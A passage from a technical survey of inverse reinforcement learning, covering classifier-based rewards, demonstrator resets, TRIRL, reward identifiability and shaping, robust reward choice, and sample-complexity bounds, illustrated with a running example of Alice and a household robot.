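Pairs are also useful when the demonstrator is a person and the learner is a simulated character. *AMP* (2021) trains characters on motion clips, which record no actions. A person's body differs from the character's, so some recorded pairs may be physically impossible for the character. The paper reports that the classifier is still an effective guide for a wide range of movements.

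### Examples of success

Suppose Alice gives the robot fifty photographs of rooms that she has finished tidying. Because she chose only finished rooms, the photographs are not a representative sample of the states she visits. A learner that matched their distribution would try to be in a tidy room at every step. It would treat a room with half the toys in the box as a mistake, even though every tidying job passes through such a state.

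Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, separate the two kinds of evidence by asking when a success event should happen. Each state and action has a probability $p$ of producing the event, and the reward is $\ln p$. If the event should happen at every step, the problem is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which needs full demonstrations. If it should happen at one particular time, or at least once at any time, examples of the outcome are enough. For "at least once", the value of an action is

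$$Q(s,a) = \ln\Big(p(s,a) + \big(1 - p(s,a)\big)\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]\Big).$$

The choice can reverse what the robot does. Suppose its goal is the purple door, and the learned $p$ is 0.9 at the door, 0.01 in the corridor and 0.05 in a cupboard with a slightly purple wall. The robot has six steps. It can walk down the corridor for five steps and reach the door on the sixth, or spend all six in the cupboard. The event is about 170 times more likely to happen at every step if the robot stays in the cupboard than if it walks to the door. The probability that the event happens at least once is 90% if it walks to the door and 26% if it stays in the cupboard.

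Fu and colleagues learn $p$ by training a classifier to tell the success examples from the states that the current policy visits. A classifier trained once on a fixed set of failures would be easier to exploit, because the policy could learn to reach unfamiliar states that the classifier wrongly labels as successes.

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) goes further and learns no separate reward. Its classifier $C(s,a)$ estimates whether the policy will solve the task later. Training pushes the output towards 1 for the success examples. For other transitions, the target depends on the classifier's own output at the next step:

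$$y = \frac{\gamma w}{1 + \gamma w}, \qquad w = \frac{C(s',a')}{1 - C(s',a')}.$$

If the next output is 0.75 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is about 0.73, and one step further back it is about 0.71. Predicted success falls gradually with distance from the goal, which guides the policy toward the goal. But these outputs depend on the dynamics and the policy, so they can't be reused as a reward in another house.

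### Starting where the demonstrator has been

Methods that fully optimise a policy after each change to the reward can spend most of their effort on exploration. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a tree in which the agent goes left or right at every step and the demonstrator always goes left. A partly learned reward may give one point for the demonstrator's final position and one for some wrong position. With 20 steps, the agent may have to search about a million final positions to find the wrong one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that the number of interactions these methods need can grow exponentially with the horizon.

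The search is unnecessary, because the learner only has to do as well as the demonstrator, and the demonstrations already show which states the demonstrator visits. Swamy and colleagues reset the learner to those states. One of their algorithms starts the learner in the demonstrator's last decision state, trains it to act there, and then moves the starting point back one step at a time, holding the later choices fixed. In the tree, this takes 20 choices between two actions. In general, the number of interactions per stage grows only polynomially with the horizon.

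The drawback of this saving is that a policy trained from the demonstrator's states may act poorly after an early mistake takes it to states the demonstrator didn't visit. In the worst case, an average training error of $\epsilon$ leads to a shortfall proportional to $\epsilon T^2$, whereas the ordinary approach has a bound of $\epsilon T$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, $\epsilon T^2$ is 10 and $\epsilon T$ is 0.1.

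Swamy and colleagues also tried a compromise called FILTER, which mixes resets with ordinary starts. They gave every method 25 demonstrations and, in the locomotion tasks, sometimes replaced the policy's action with a random one. FILTER found good policies faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of five environments. For locomotion, resetting half the time worked better than resetting every time, perhaps because the robot also had to practise accelerating from a standstill. Resetting every time worked better in mazes, where exploration is harder.

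The resets affect only how the policy trains. To update the reward, Swamy and colleagues compare complete runs from the normal starting states, which worked better than comparing the partial runs that follow a reset.

Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, show when the quadratic cost is avoidable. The learner's set of possible policies must be rich enough to come close to the best action across the demonstrator's states, whatever the current reward and policy. They measure the remaining gap by $\epsilon_\Pi$. With unlimited demonstrator data, horizon $H$, $n$ reward updates and a set $R$ of candidate rewards, the shortfall is at most

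$$H^2 \epsilon + H \epsilon_\Pi + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln |R|}{n}}.$$

More practice reduces the first term and more reward updates reduce the last. Only a richer set of policies reduces the middle term, which is quadratic in the worst case, when $\epsilon_\Pi = H$.

When demonstrator states are scarce, Espinosa Dice and colleagues also reset the learner to states from a worse policy. Their guarantee for these extra states depends on the largest ratio, across states, of how often the demonstrator visits a state to how often the worse policy does. If Alice spends 10% of her time in a room and the worse policy spends 1%, that room's ratio is 10. If the worse policy never goes there, the ratio is infinite and the extra data add nothing to the guarantee.

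Resets require full states and a simulator that can start in any of them, and these are rarely available for a real robot. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) instead adds the demonstrator's transitions to the stored experience used to train the policy. This works without resets but requires the demonstrator's actions. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports reaching 90% of expert performance on four MuJoCo tasks after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps with the same technique.

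### Small policy updates with an exact reward

The most recent methods try to combine GAIL's low-compute policy updates with a reward that remains useful afterwards. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) does this with updates guaranteed to increase the likelihood of the demonstrator's behaviour. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar guarantee for matching distributions of states and actions.

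Their algorithm, TRIRL, first uses a classifier to estimate $\ell = \ln(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, the log ratio of the demonstrator's visits to the current policy's. It then proposes a new reward:

$$\tilde r = (1-\epsilon)\, r + \epsilon \beta\, \ell.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\beta$ sets the importance of matching relative to entropy. The policy improves on $\tilde r$ only within a trust region, which limits how much its action probabilities can change. The result is not optimal for $\tilde r$. But Diwan and colleagues prove that it is exactly optimal for the reward obtained by replacing $\epsilon$ with the smaller step

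$$\epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon}{1+\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy within the region. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\eta = 3$, TRIRL keeps 95% of the old reward and adds 5% of $\beta\ell$. The proof works because a penalty for leaving the old policy is equivalent to adding some of the old reward plus shaping. Each round therefore ends with a matched reward and policy, without a full search.

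The guarantee assumes exact ratios, but in practice neural networks only approximate them. Diwan and colleagues tested TRIRL on five MuJoCo robots and a four-legged robot with 30 demonstrations per task. They also tested it on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, with about 35 motion-capture trajectories for walking and 9 for running. These trajectories did not include actions, so the classifier compared pairs of successive states.

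Across all tasks, TRIRL scored 0.79 on a scale where the expert scores 1. GAIL scored 0.33, AIRL 0.17 and the method from *AMP* 0.12. GAIL typically failed when its classifier became nearly perfect, while TRIRL remained stable. In a further comparison, Successor Feature Matching, a non-adversarial method from 2025, did about as well as TRIRL on the half-cheetah but worse on the other four MuJoCo robots.

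TRIRL's advantage probably comes from more reliable optimisation rather than from learning more from each demonstration. Its performance changed between 1, 10 and 30 trajectories in roughly the same way as that of most earlier methods.

The learned rewards also worked better for training new policies. Diwan and colleagues tested this with a version of TRIRL whose reward is linear in learned features. On the half-cheetah, the original TRIRL policy scored 0.83, and new policies trained on the frozen reward scored 0.70. The corresponding scores for AIRL were 0.39 and 0.08. Policies trained on the TRIRL reward scored 0.63 when the cheetah had to run into a constant wind and 0.30 under Martian gravity.

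## What no number of states can settle

More demonstrations would not necessarily have made TRIRL's rewards work better in the wind or under Martian gravity, because more data reduces only part of a learner's uncertainty about a reward. Suppose Alice lives in two rooms, A and B, and whenever she is in A, she leaves with probability 80%. After ten of these choices, the learner's estimate of that probability has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and after a thousand, about 1.3. But many different rewards would make her leave with exactly that probability, and the learner could not tell which one is hers even after a million observations.

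Villin and colleagues express the difference as a curvature, which measures how strongly the demonstrator's policy responds to a small change in the reward. The stronger the response, the fewer demonstrations the learner needs to detect the change. Where the curvature is zero, the policy doesn't respond, so the learner can't detect the change from any number of demonstrations.

To isolate the part that no number of states can settle, we assume that the learner knows the dynamics and Alice's policy exactly. This is more than it could learn from unordered states, which would not even show which way she walked around the ring of twelve rooms.

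### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains all the rewards under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, an optimal policy is one that maximizes expected return plus the entropy bonus.

The size of the set of rewards that fit Alice's policy depends on the behavioural model. If she always takes the best action, her policy shows which action is best but not by how much. A reward of 1 for the action she takes in each state and 0 for every other action will always fit. If she is Boltzmann-rational, her policy reveals more, because the odds of her choosing one action over another show how far apart their values are.

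Even then, one number per state remains undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain this with a count in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. In Alice's two rooms, with the actions "stay" and "move", there are four rewards to find and only two independent probabilities to find them from.

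### Shaping

The free numbers correspond to shaping. Take any function $c(s)$ of the state and change the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Alice now receives an extra $c$ for the state she is in and pays the discounted $c$ of the state she is about to enter.

To see that her policy stays the same, let $Q$ and $V$ solve the soft Bellman equations for $r$, with no final time step. Adding $c(s)$ to both of them solves the equations for $\tilde r$:

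$$\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') + c(s')] = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] + c(s) = Q(s,a) + c(s),$$

$$\ln \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a) + c(s)\big) = V(s) + c(s).$$

The second line holds because adding the same number to every exponent adds that number to the logarithm of the sum. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves this identity and shows that the equations have only one solution when the discount is below 1. The policy is $\exp(Q - V)$, so $c(s)$ cancels.

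In the two rooms, let $\gamma = 0.9$, $c(A) = 10$ and $c(B) = 0$. Staying keeps Alice where she is, and moving takes her to the other room.

| Choice | Change in reward now | Change in discounted future value | Total change | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | +1 | +9 | +10 | 20% |
| Move from A | +10 | 0 | +10 | 80% |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Move from B | −9 | +9 | 0 | 20% |

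The reward for moving from A has risen by 9 relative to the reward for staying, but moving also gives up a room whose value has risen by 10, which is worth 9 after discounting. The value of both options in A rises by 10, and the value of both options in B doesn't change, so every choice keeps its probability even though the immediate rewards look very different.

### The logarithm of the policy

One feasible reward requires no inference about goals at all. Set

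$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is Alice's own policy. If every state has value 0, then $Q$ equals this reward, and $V(s) = \ln \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \ln 1 = 0$, as required. The resulting policy is $\exp(\ln \pi)$, which is $\pi$. In the two rooms, the reward is −0.22 for each action that Alice takes 80% of the time and −1.61 for each one that she takes 20% of the time. It describes someone who doesn't care which room she is in but likes some actions for their own sake.

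Cao and colleagues prove that every feasible reward for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is this one plus shaping (in units where the entropy bonus has weight 1):

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')].$$

Data about Alice's behaviour can determine the logarithm but say nothing about $c$.

For some purposes the logarithm is enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that it gives the right difference in value between any two policies, provided the dynamics and the discount stay the same. The reason is that shaping terms cancel along a path:

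$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[c(s_t) - \gamma\, c(s_{t+1})\big] = c(s_0).$$

With the numbers in the table, staying in A forever adds 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10. Moving to B at once and staying there adds 10 on the first step and nothing after that. Every policy gains the same 10 when it starts from A, so their ranking doesn't change. The log-policy reward therefore meets the same-ranking standard in Alice's own house, even though the learner has only copied her.

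The log-policy reward fails when the house changes. Suppose Alice really wants to be in B, which gives her a reward of 1.54 per step, while A gives her nothing. Ending up in B is then worth $0.9 \times 1.54 = 1.39$ more than ending up in A, which produces the observed odds of 4 to 1. If the house changes so that "stay" takes her to the other room and "move" leaves her where she is, Alice would adapt and still spend about 80% of her time in B. But under the log-policy reward every state has value 0 whatever the dynamics, so the predicted probabilities of "stay" and "move" don't change, and the learner predicts that she will spend 80% of her time in A.

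Changing the discount factor causes a similar error. If $\gamma$ falls to 0.5, Alice chooses B about 68% of the time under the true reward, but the log-policy reward still predicts 80%.

Shaping goes wrong here because the learner calculated $\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$ for the old dynamics. The bonus of 10 for moving from A offsets the loss of a valuable room. If the door jams and "move" leaves Alice in A, the correct bonus is 1, and the other 9 becomes a real incentive to push at the door. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping is harmless under any dynamics if it depends on the state that actually follows. A learner that sees only one house can't tell whether its error has this harmless form.

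### Rooms that Alice never enters

Shaping is one reason that Alice's behavior doesn't determine her reward, and unreachable states are another. A locked cellar, like the vases she never went near, could have any reward without changing what she does. That reward starts to matter if a robot has a key to the cellar.

A cellar that Alice could enter but never does is slightly more informative. Suppose she always acts optimally and stays in a room worth 1 per step. The cellar's reward must be at most 1 per step, or she would go there, but it could be 0.9 or minus a million. If Alice were Boltzmann-rational, the learner could eventually find out which, because she would take every action with some positive probability and so enter every state she can reach, though this could take a long time.

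### Assuming that only the state matters

The ambiguity shrinks if the learner can rule out some kinds of reward in advance. One common assumption is that the reward depends on the state alone. In the two rooms, "stay" and "move" must then pay the same in A, which forces

$$0.9\,\big[V(B) - V(A)\big] = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2},$$

and the only remaining solution is that B pays 1.54 more per step than A. A constant added to both rooms still makes no difference to anything Alice does.

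The assumption is partly testable. If Alice left A 80% of the time but stayed in B 60% of the time, her choices in the two rooms would imply different values for $V(B) - V(A)$, and no state-only reward would fit her policy exactly. Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution in such cases to keep the reward's dependence on actions small.

A state-only reward can also remain ambiguous. Suppose every step takes Alice from the ground floor to the upper floor or back again. Adding 9 to every ground-floor reward and subtracting 10 from every upstairs reward leaves her policy unchanged, because $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. To rule this out, Cao and colleagues require that chains of linked states connect the whole environment. Two states are linked if Alice could step to either from some common state. A and B are linked because she can reach both from A. Cao and colleagues prove that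 the requirement is necessary and sufficient when the dynamics are deterministic, and also when the actions in each state are varied enough.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features can also help identify it. Shaping can then mislead the learner only when some combination of the features is itself a shaping term. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from finance, a 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest. Two versions of the firm facing different levels of random shocks do not identify an unrestricted reward. When the reward is a sum of three features (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the same two versions identify the weights exactly, without even a free constant. This requires the true reward to be such a sum, and the data may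 not reveal it if it isn't.

### Watching the same demonstrator elsewhere

A learner that won't restrict the reward can look for more varied evidence instead. In the rewired house, the true reward and the log-policy reward predict opposite behaviour, so watching Alice there would show which is wrong. Watching her act under a different discount can also distinguish between rewards. The shaping in the table adds 10 to every return from A when $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it adds only 2 for staying in A forever but still adds 10 for moving to B and staying there, so Alice's behaviour would reveal the shaping.

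Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if they differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong reward. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test that a computer can run. Let $P^i_a$ be the matrix of next-state probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

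$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

The matrix has $2n$ columns, one for the value of each state in each environment, and the required rank is $2n - 1$ because one constant remains free. For Alice's house before and after the rewiring, the matrix has rank 3, which meets the requirement.

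Fairly small differences between demonstrators can be enough to recover the reward. In a gridworld with 100 states, Rolland and colleagues recovered it from two demonstrators whose moves had noise levels of 0.2 and 0.4. They also recovered it when only the discount differed. But a tiny error in the dynamics can change a matrix's rank, so a learner using estimated dynamics needs a safety margin. If the error in each matrix is at most $\epsilon$, the rank test is reliable when the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount. For four actions and a discount of 0.9, that threshold is about $2.5\epsilon$.

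A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. On her last step, Alice has no future to consider, so her choice depends only on differences in immediate reward. If she is rewarded only for being in B when she acts, she will be indifferent between staying and moving. Under the shaped reward from the table, she would almost always move out of A. For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues show that if she can stay put in her starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, any horizon of at least $d+1$ steps identifies the reward up to a constant. The learner has to know the reward for the final state, and it needs many runs to estimate Alice's policy at each time step. It must also assume that her reward doesn't change as the deadline approaches.

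All these methods assume that Alice wants the same things in every setting, but someone who walks carefully around a vase in her own house may be less careful in a hotel.

### Liking the weather

Rolland and colleagues prove that when part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including Alice's actions, the reward can never be fully identified, however many environments the learner sees. For example, Alice can't change the weather, so her choices are the same whether she loves sunshine or hates it.

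This sort of ignorance is often harmless, because a robot that can't change the weather doesn't need to know which weather the demonstrator prefers. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the more practical question of whether every reward that fits the observed environments produces optimal behaviour in a new one. This is true exactly when watching a demonstrator in the new environment would not narrow the feasible set any further.

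One test used a gridworld where wind pushes the agent. Four demonstrators, each used to a different wind pattern, were not enough to identify the reward, but the rewards that fitted all four produced optimal behaviour under new winds. Adding a fifth demonstrator made no further difference. In the investment model, demonstrators who faced shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict behaviour under shocks of size 0.6.

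### Choosing under ambiguity

Often the learner has one demonstrator in one house and no good reason to restrict the reward. Most methods then return an arbitrary member of the feasible set. A normalisation at least makes the choice explicit, but it is an assumption rather than evidence. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) needs a normalisation for the reward it transfers to new dynamics to be well defined.

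Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error over the feasible set. In their example, Alice drives on a three-lane road and values the objects she passes. From six demonstrations and comparisons, the learner estimates how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. Feasible rewards give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the robust answer is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The answer from an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by up to 1.64.

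The range matters more than the midpoint because it includes zero, so the evidence doesn't show which way of driving Alice prefers. A learner that returned only one feasible reward would have hidden this.

Guarding against the worst case can make a robot very cautious, and the best policy for the worst case is often hard to compute. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) minimises the average shortfall instead. Returns are linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average shortfall is the one that is optimal for the average reward, or centroid.

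Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, they have to average over a bounded part of the feasible set. They bound the values that the rewards imply, which makes all demonstrator policies equally likely before the learner has seen any data. Limiting the rewards themselves to between −1 and 1 would make some policies more likely than others. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator whose policy reaches every state, the centroid is then the log-policy reward, up to rescaling, because every $c$ in the average has a matching $-c$ and the shaping cancels. For an optimal demonstrator, the centroid in each state she visited is 1 for the action she took and 0 for the others. In states she never visited, every action gets the same value, which is 0.2 if there are five actions.

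These centroids are easy to estimate, but they favour repeating the demonstrator's actions over reaching the same places. Lazzati and Metelli tested them in a gridworld with the arrow actions reversed, and the resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrated actions wherever the demonstrator had been. In Alice's rewired house, a robot that planned with the centroid would go to A and stay there, even though she prefers B. If the learner knew that only the room mattered to her, the feasible set would shrink to a single reward, apart from the constant, and the robot would go to B.

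## How many samples are needed, and which states they must cover

The feasible reward set depends on what Alice does in every state and on where every action leads. In practice, a learner has to estimate both from limited data that may not cover every state.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the condition is a list of inequalities, one for each state and each action Alice does not take there. Let $V(s)$ be the value of state $s$ if Alice follows her own policy from there, and let $a^*$ be her action in $s$. Her policy is optimal exactly when

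$$\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a] \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every other action } a.$$

Each $V(s)$ is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the inequalities are linear and a linear programme can search for a solution. A reward of zero always satisfies them. To avoid it, the programme looks for the reward that maximises

$$\sum_s \min_{a \ne a^*} \Big( \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a^*] - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a] \Big) - \lambda \sum_s |r(s)|,$$

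with a cap on the size of any one reward. The first sum favours rewards under which Alice's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and the second favours small rewards. Both are preferences of the designer, since nothing in Alice's behaviour shows that her own reward has wide margins.

A learner can't check every state in a large or continuous space. Arora and Doshi describe the usual remedy, which is to sample a large subset of the states and impose the inequalities only there.

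### What an omitted state can hide

Suppose Alice's house has a hall worth 0 per step, a kitchen worth 1 and a cellar worth an unknown amount $c$. She can stay where she is or walk between the hall and either of the other rooms. From the hall she goes to the kitchen and stays there, and from the cellar she goes back to the hall. With a discount factor of 0.9, the kitchen has a value of 10, the hall 9 and the cellar $c + 8.1$.

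| State | Inequality | Limit on $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 10 ≥ 9 | None |
| Hall | 10 ≥ $c$ + 8.1 | At most 1.9 |
| Cellar | 9 ≥ $c$ + 8.1 | At most 0.9 |

If the sample omits the cellar, the learner may accept $c = 1.5$. A robot planning with that reward would go to the cellar and stay, because 1.5 per step is worth 15 in the long run. The inequality for the hall doesn't rule out $c = 1.5$, because it assumes Alice would leave the cellar after one step.

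*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) considers environments whose rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. In these environments, changing Alice's action in a single state can shrink the feasible set from infinitely many rewards to one, or do the reverse. To recover the exact set, a learner therefore needs her exact policy almost everywhere.

### Random checks in a continuous space

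A learner that wants only one good reward can tolerate some gaps. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, bound the error that the gaps cause. They work with costs, so lower totals are better, and look for a cost $c$ and a value function $u$ that make

$$g(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[u(s')] - u(s)$$

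at least $-\epsilon$ for every state and action, while its discounted total along Alice's behaviour is at most $\epsilon$. Roughly, $g$ is the price of choosing $a$ instead of the best action. The two conditions mean that no action is much better than $u$ allows for and that Alice's own actions waste very little. Her policy is then within $\epsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal, which is $11\epsilon$ for a discount of 0.9 and $101\epsilon$ for 0.99. A further condition, that $g$ must integrate to 1, excludes costs that are the same everywhere.

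The learner checks the lower limit on $g$ only at $N$ randomly chosen state-action pairs. One part of the guarantee, a general result on random constraints, bounds the share of the state-action space where the limit fails. With 13 unknowns, as in an experiment by Kamoutsi and colleagues, about 2,060 random pairs give 95% confidence that the limit fails on at most 1% of the space.

When $g$ is smooth, limiting the share of the space where failures occur also limits their size. Suppose failures cover at most 1% of the space and $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A failure larger than $\epsilon$ at one point then implies some failure everywhere within a distance of $\epsilon/L$. If that neighbourhood would fill more than 1% of the space, no failure can be larger than $\epsilon$.

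The neighbourhood shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies $N$ by about $2^d$, where $d$ is the total number of state and action dimensions. The factor is 4 with one state dimension and one action dimension, and about 131,000 with the half-cheetah's 17 state dimensions alone.

Only the number of simulator samples grows exponentially with the dimension. When the learner also has to estimate Alice's behaviour from trajectories, the number of trajectories the guarantee requires grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, whatever the dimension. In tests on a control problem with a one-dimensional state, the method needed far fewer samples than the theory requires.

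Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest that choosing the pairs from the states the expert visits might further reduce the number needed. That would be risky in Alice's house. She spends no time in the cellar, so the sample would miss the only inequality that keeps the robot out of it.

### Finding one reward with query access

Suppose the state space is finite and the learner can query any state and action to get a sampled next state and a sampled demonstrator action. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) treat the demonstrator's policy as known and ask how many samples of the dynamics the learner needs. They require that policy to be optimal for the learned reward under the true dynamics, although the learner has only estimates of those dynamics.

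Estimation errors shift Ng and Russell's inequalities slightly, so the learner needs a reward that satisfies them with room to spare. Komanduru and Honorio scale the reward so that its absolute values sum to 1. They then assume that, under some such reward, Alice's action beats every alternative by at least $\beta$ in every state. If the estimated coefficients of the inequalities are wrong by at most $\beta/2$, their algorithm finds a suitable reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the required number of samples grows as

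$$\frac{n^2}{\beta^2} \log(nk).$$

If every non-zero reward that fits Alice's policy leaves her indifferent between actions in some state, $\beta$ is zero and no finite sample is enough, because the slightest error could turn a tie into a contradiction. The learner would then find no suitable reward.

The constants in the theorem are also large. Suppose Alice can move freely between two rooms, the discount is 0.9, and the margin is as wide as possible ($\beta = 1$). If the learner starts in each room half the time, the theorem requires about 27 million samples for 95% confidence. A person could work out the layout after trying each action once. Bounds like this are more useful for showing how the number of samples needed grows than for planning an experiment.

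In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Komanduru and Honorio prove that no algorithm can succeed in general with fewer than order $n \log n$ samples. They construct many problems with almost the same dynamics, in which the reward that works for one problem fails for all the others. The learner must collect enough transitions to tell which problem it faces. For 1,000 states and four actions, leaving out the constants and $\beta$, the lower bound is about 7,000 and the upper bound about 8 million, so the true growth rate could be anywhere between those of the two bounds.

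### Finding the whole feasible set

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a much stricter standard. Every reward in the true feasible set must be within $\epsilon$ of some reward in the estimated set, for every state, action and time step, and the same must hold in the other direction. They prove that any algorithm that meets this standard with probability $1-\delta$ needs, in the worst case, a number of queries of order

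$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the horizon. The factors have separate causes:

- There are $SAH$ combinations of state, action and time step. If the dynamics can change over time, the learner has to estimate each combination separately.
- A wrong prediction of the next state can matter for the rest of the run, which multiplies the error by up to $H$. Errors shrink only with the square root of the number of samples, so each combination needs about $H^2/\epsilon^2$ of them.
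- The extra $S$ arises because the next state can be any of $S$ states. The estimate has to work for every feasible reward, including one that happens to put its highest values where the estimate is worst.
- Confidence is cheap. Going from 99% to 99.99% only doubles $\log(1/\delta)$.

If the dynamics stay the same over time, the learner can pool its samples across time steps, and $H^3$ becomes $H^2$.

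A simple algorithm achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, by querying every combination equally often until all its error bounds are below $\epsilon$. Adaptive sampling can't improve the worst case much, because the learner doesn't know in advance which combinations matter. In one of the hard problems that Metelli and colleagues construct, almost every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, but one action is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. The learner can't determine the feasible rewards until it finds that action, which could be in any state at any time step. An adaptive learner may still need fewer queries on easier problems.

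The lower bound and the guarantee for uniform sampling have matching rates but very different constants. For 100 states, 5 actions, 20 time steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and 99% confidence, the lower bound is about 9 million queries, while the guarantee requires about 4 trillion.

These theorems treat Alice's policy as known. If the learner has to estimate it, it mainly needs to find out which actions she ever takes, because every action an optimal demonstrator takes is optimal, however rarely she takes it. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability for the actions she does take. Without one, she might take an action so rarely that the learner would almost never see it.

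Restricting the reward reduces ambiguity but can make the estimation less stable. Suppose Alice chooses between two levers. The first takes her to room B with a probability of 50.5% and otherwise to room A, while the second gives even odds. If she pulls the first lever and her reward depends only on the state, she can't prefer A. But if the learner estimates the 50.5% as 49.5%, it concludes that she can't prefer B. Metelli and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small errors in the dynamics can cause large errors of this kind when rewards depend only on the state. An unrestricted reward can account for the error with a tiny bonus for pulling the first lever.

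### Seeing every state that Alice visits

Most learners can't make queries and have only a fixed set of recordings. What they can infer depends on the coverage of those recordings, meaning how fully they include the states and actions that matter for the question. At a minimum, the recordings should include every state Alice ever visits.

Suppose she visits $m$ states, each of them in at least a fraction $p$ of her trajectories, and the trajectories are independent. The chance that $n$ trajectories all miss a particular state is at most $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of missing at least one is at most $m(1-p)^n$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

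$$n \ge \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

With 20 states, each in at least 5% of trajectories, 117 trajectories are enough for 95% confidence. If the rarest states appear in only 1% of trajectories, 597 are needed. Doubling the number of states to 40 while keeping $p$ at 5% raises the requirement only from 117 to 131. The number of trajectories needed therefore depends much more on how rare the rarest states are than on how many states there are.

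If Alice always does the same thing in a given state, one visit is enough to learn her choice there. If she varies, the learner needs more data to see her rare choices. Suppose there are 20 rare choices. Each belongs to a state that Alice enters once in 5% of her trajectories, and she makes that choice on 10% of those visits. Each choice then appears in 0.5% of trajectories, and the learner needs about 1,200 trajectories for a 95% chance of seeing all 20 at least once.

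The same arithmetic applies to sampled states. If Alice divides her time equally between 20 states, 50 independent samples will miss one or two of them on average, and 50 consecutive frames may miss many more.

### States chosen by another policy

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024), the states come from a sampling policy. At each step, the data record either the action Alice would take in that state or only whether she would ever take the sampling policy's action there. The paper's guarantee holds with either kind of record.

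Zhao and colleagues judge the learned rewards on the states that some evaluation policy visits. They measure coverage by comparing how often the evaluation policy and the sampling policy produce each combination of state and action:

$$\frac{1}{HS} \sum_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\text{eval}}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{sample}}(s,a)} \le C^\star.$$

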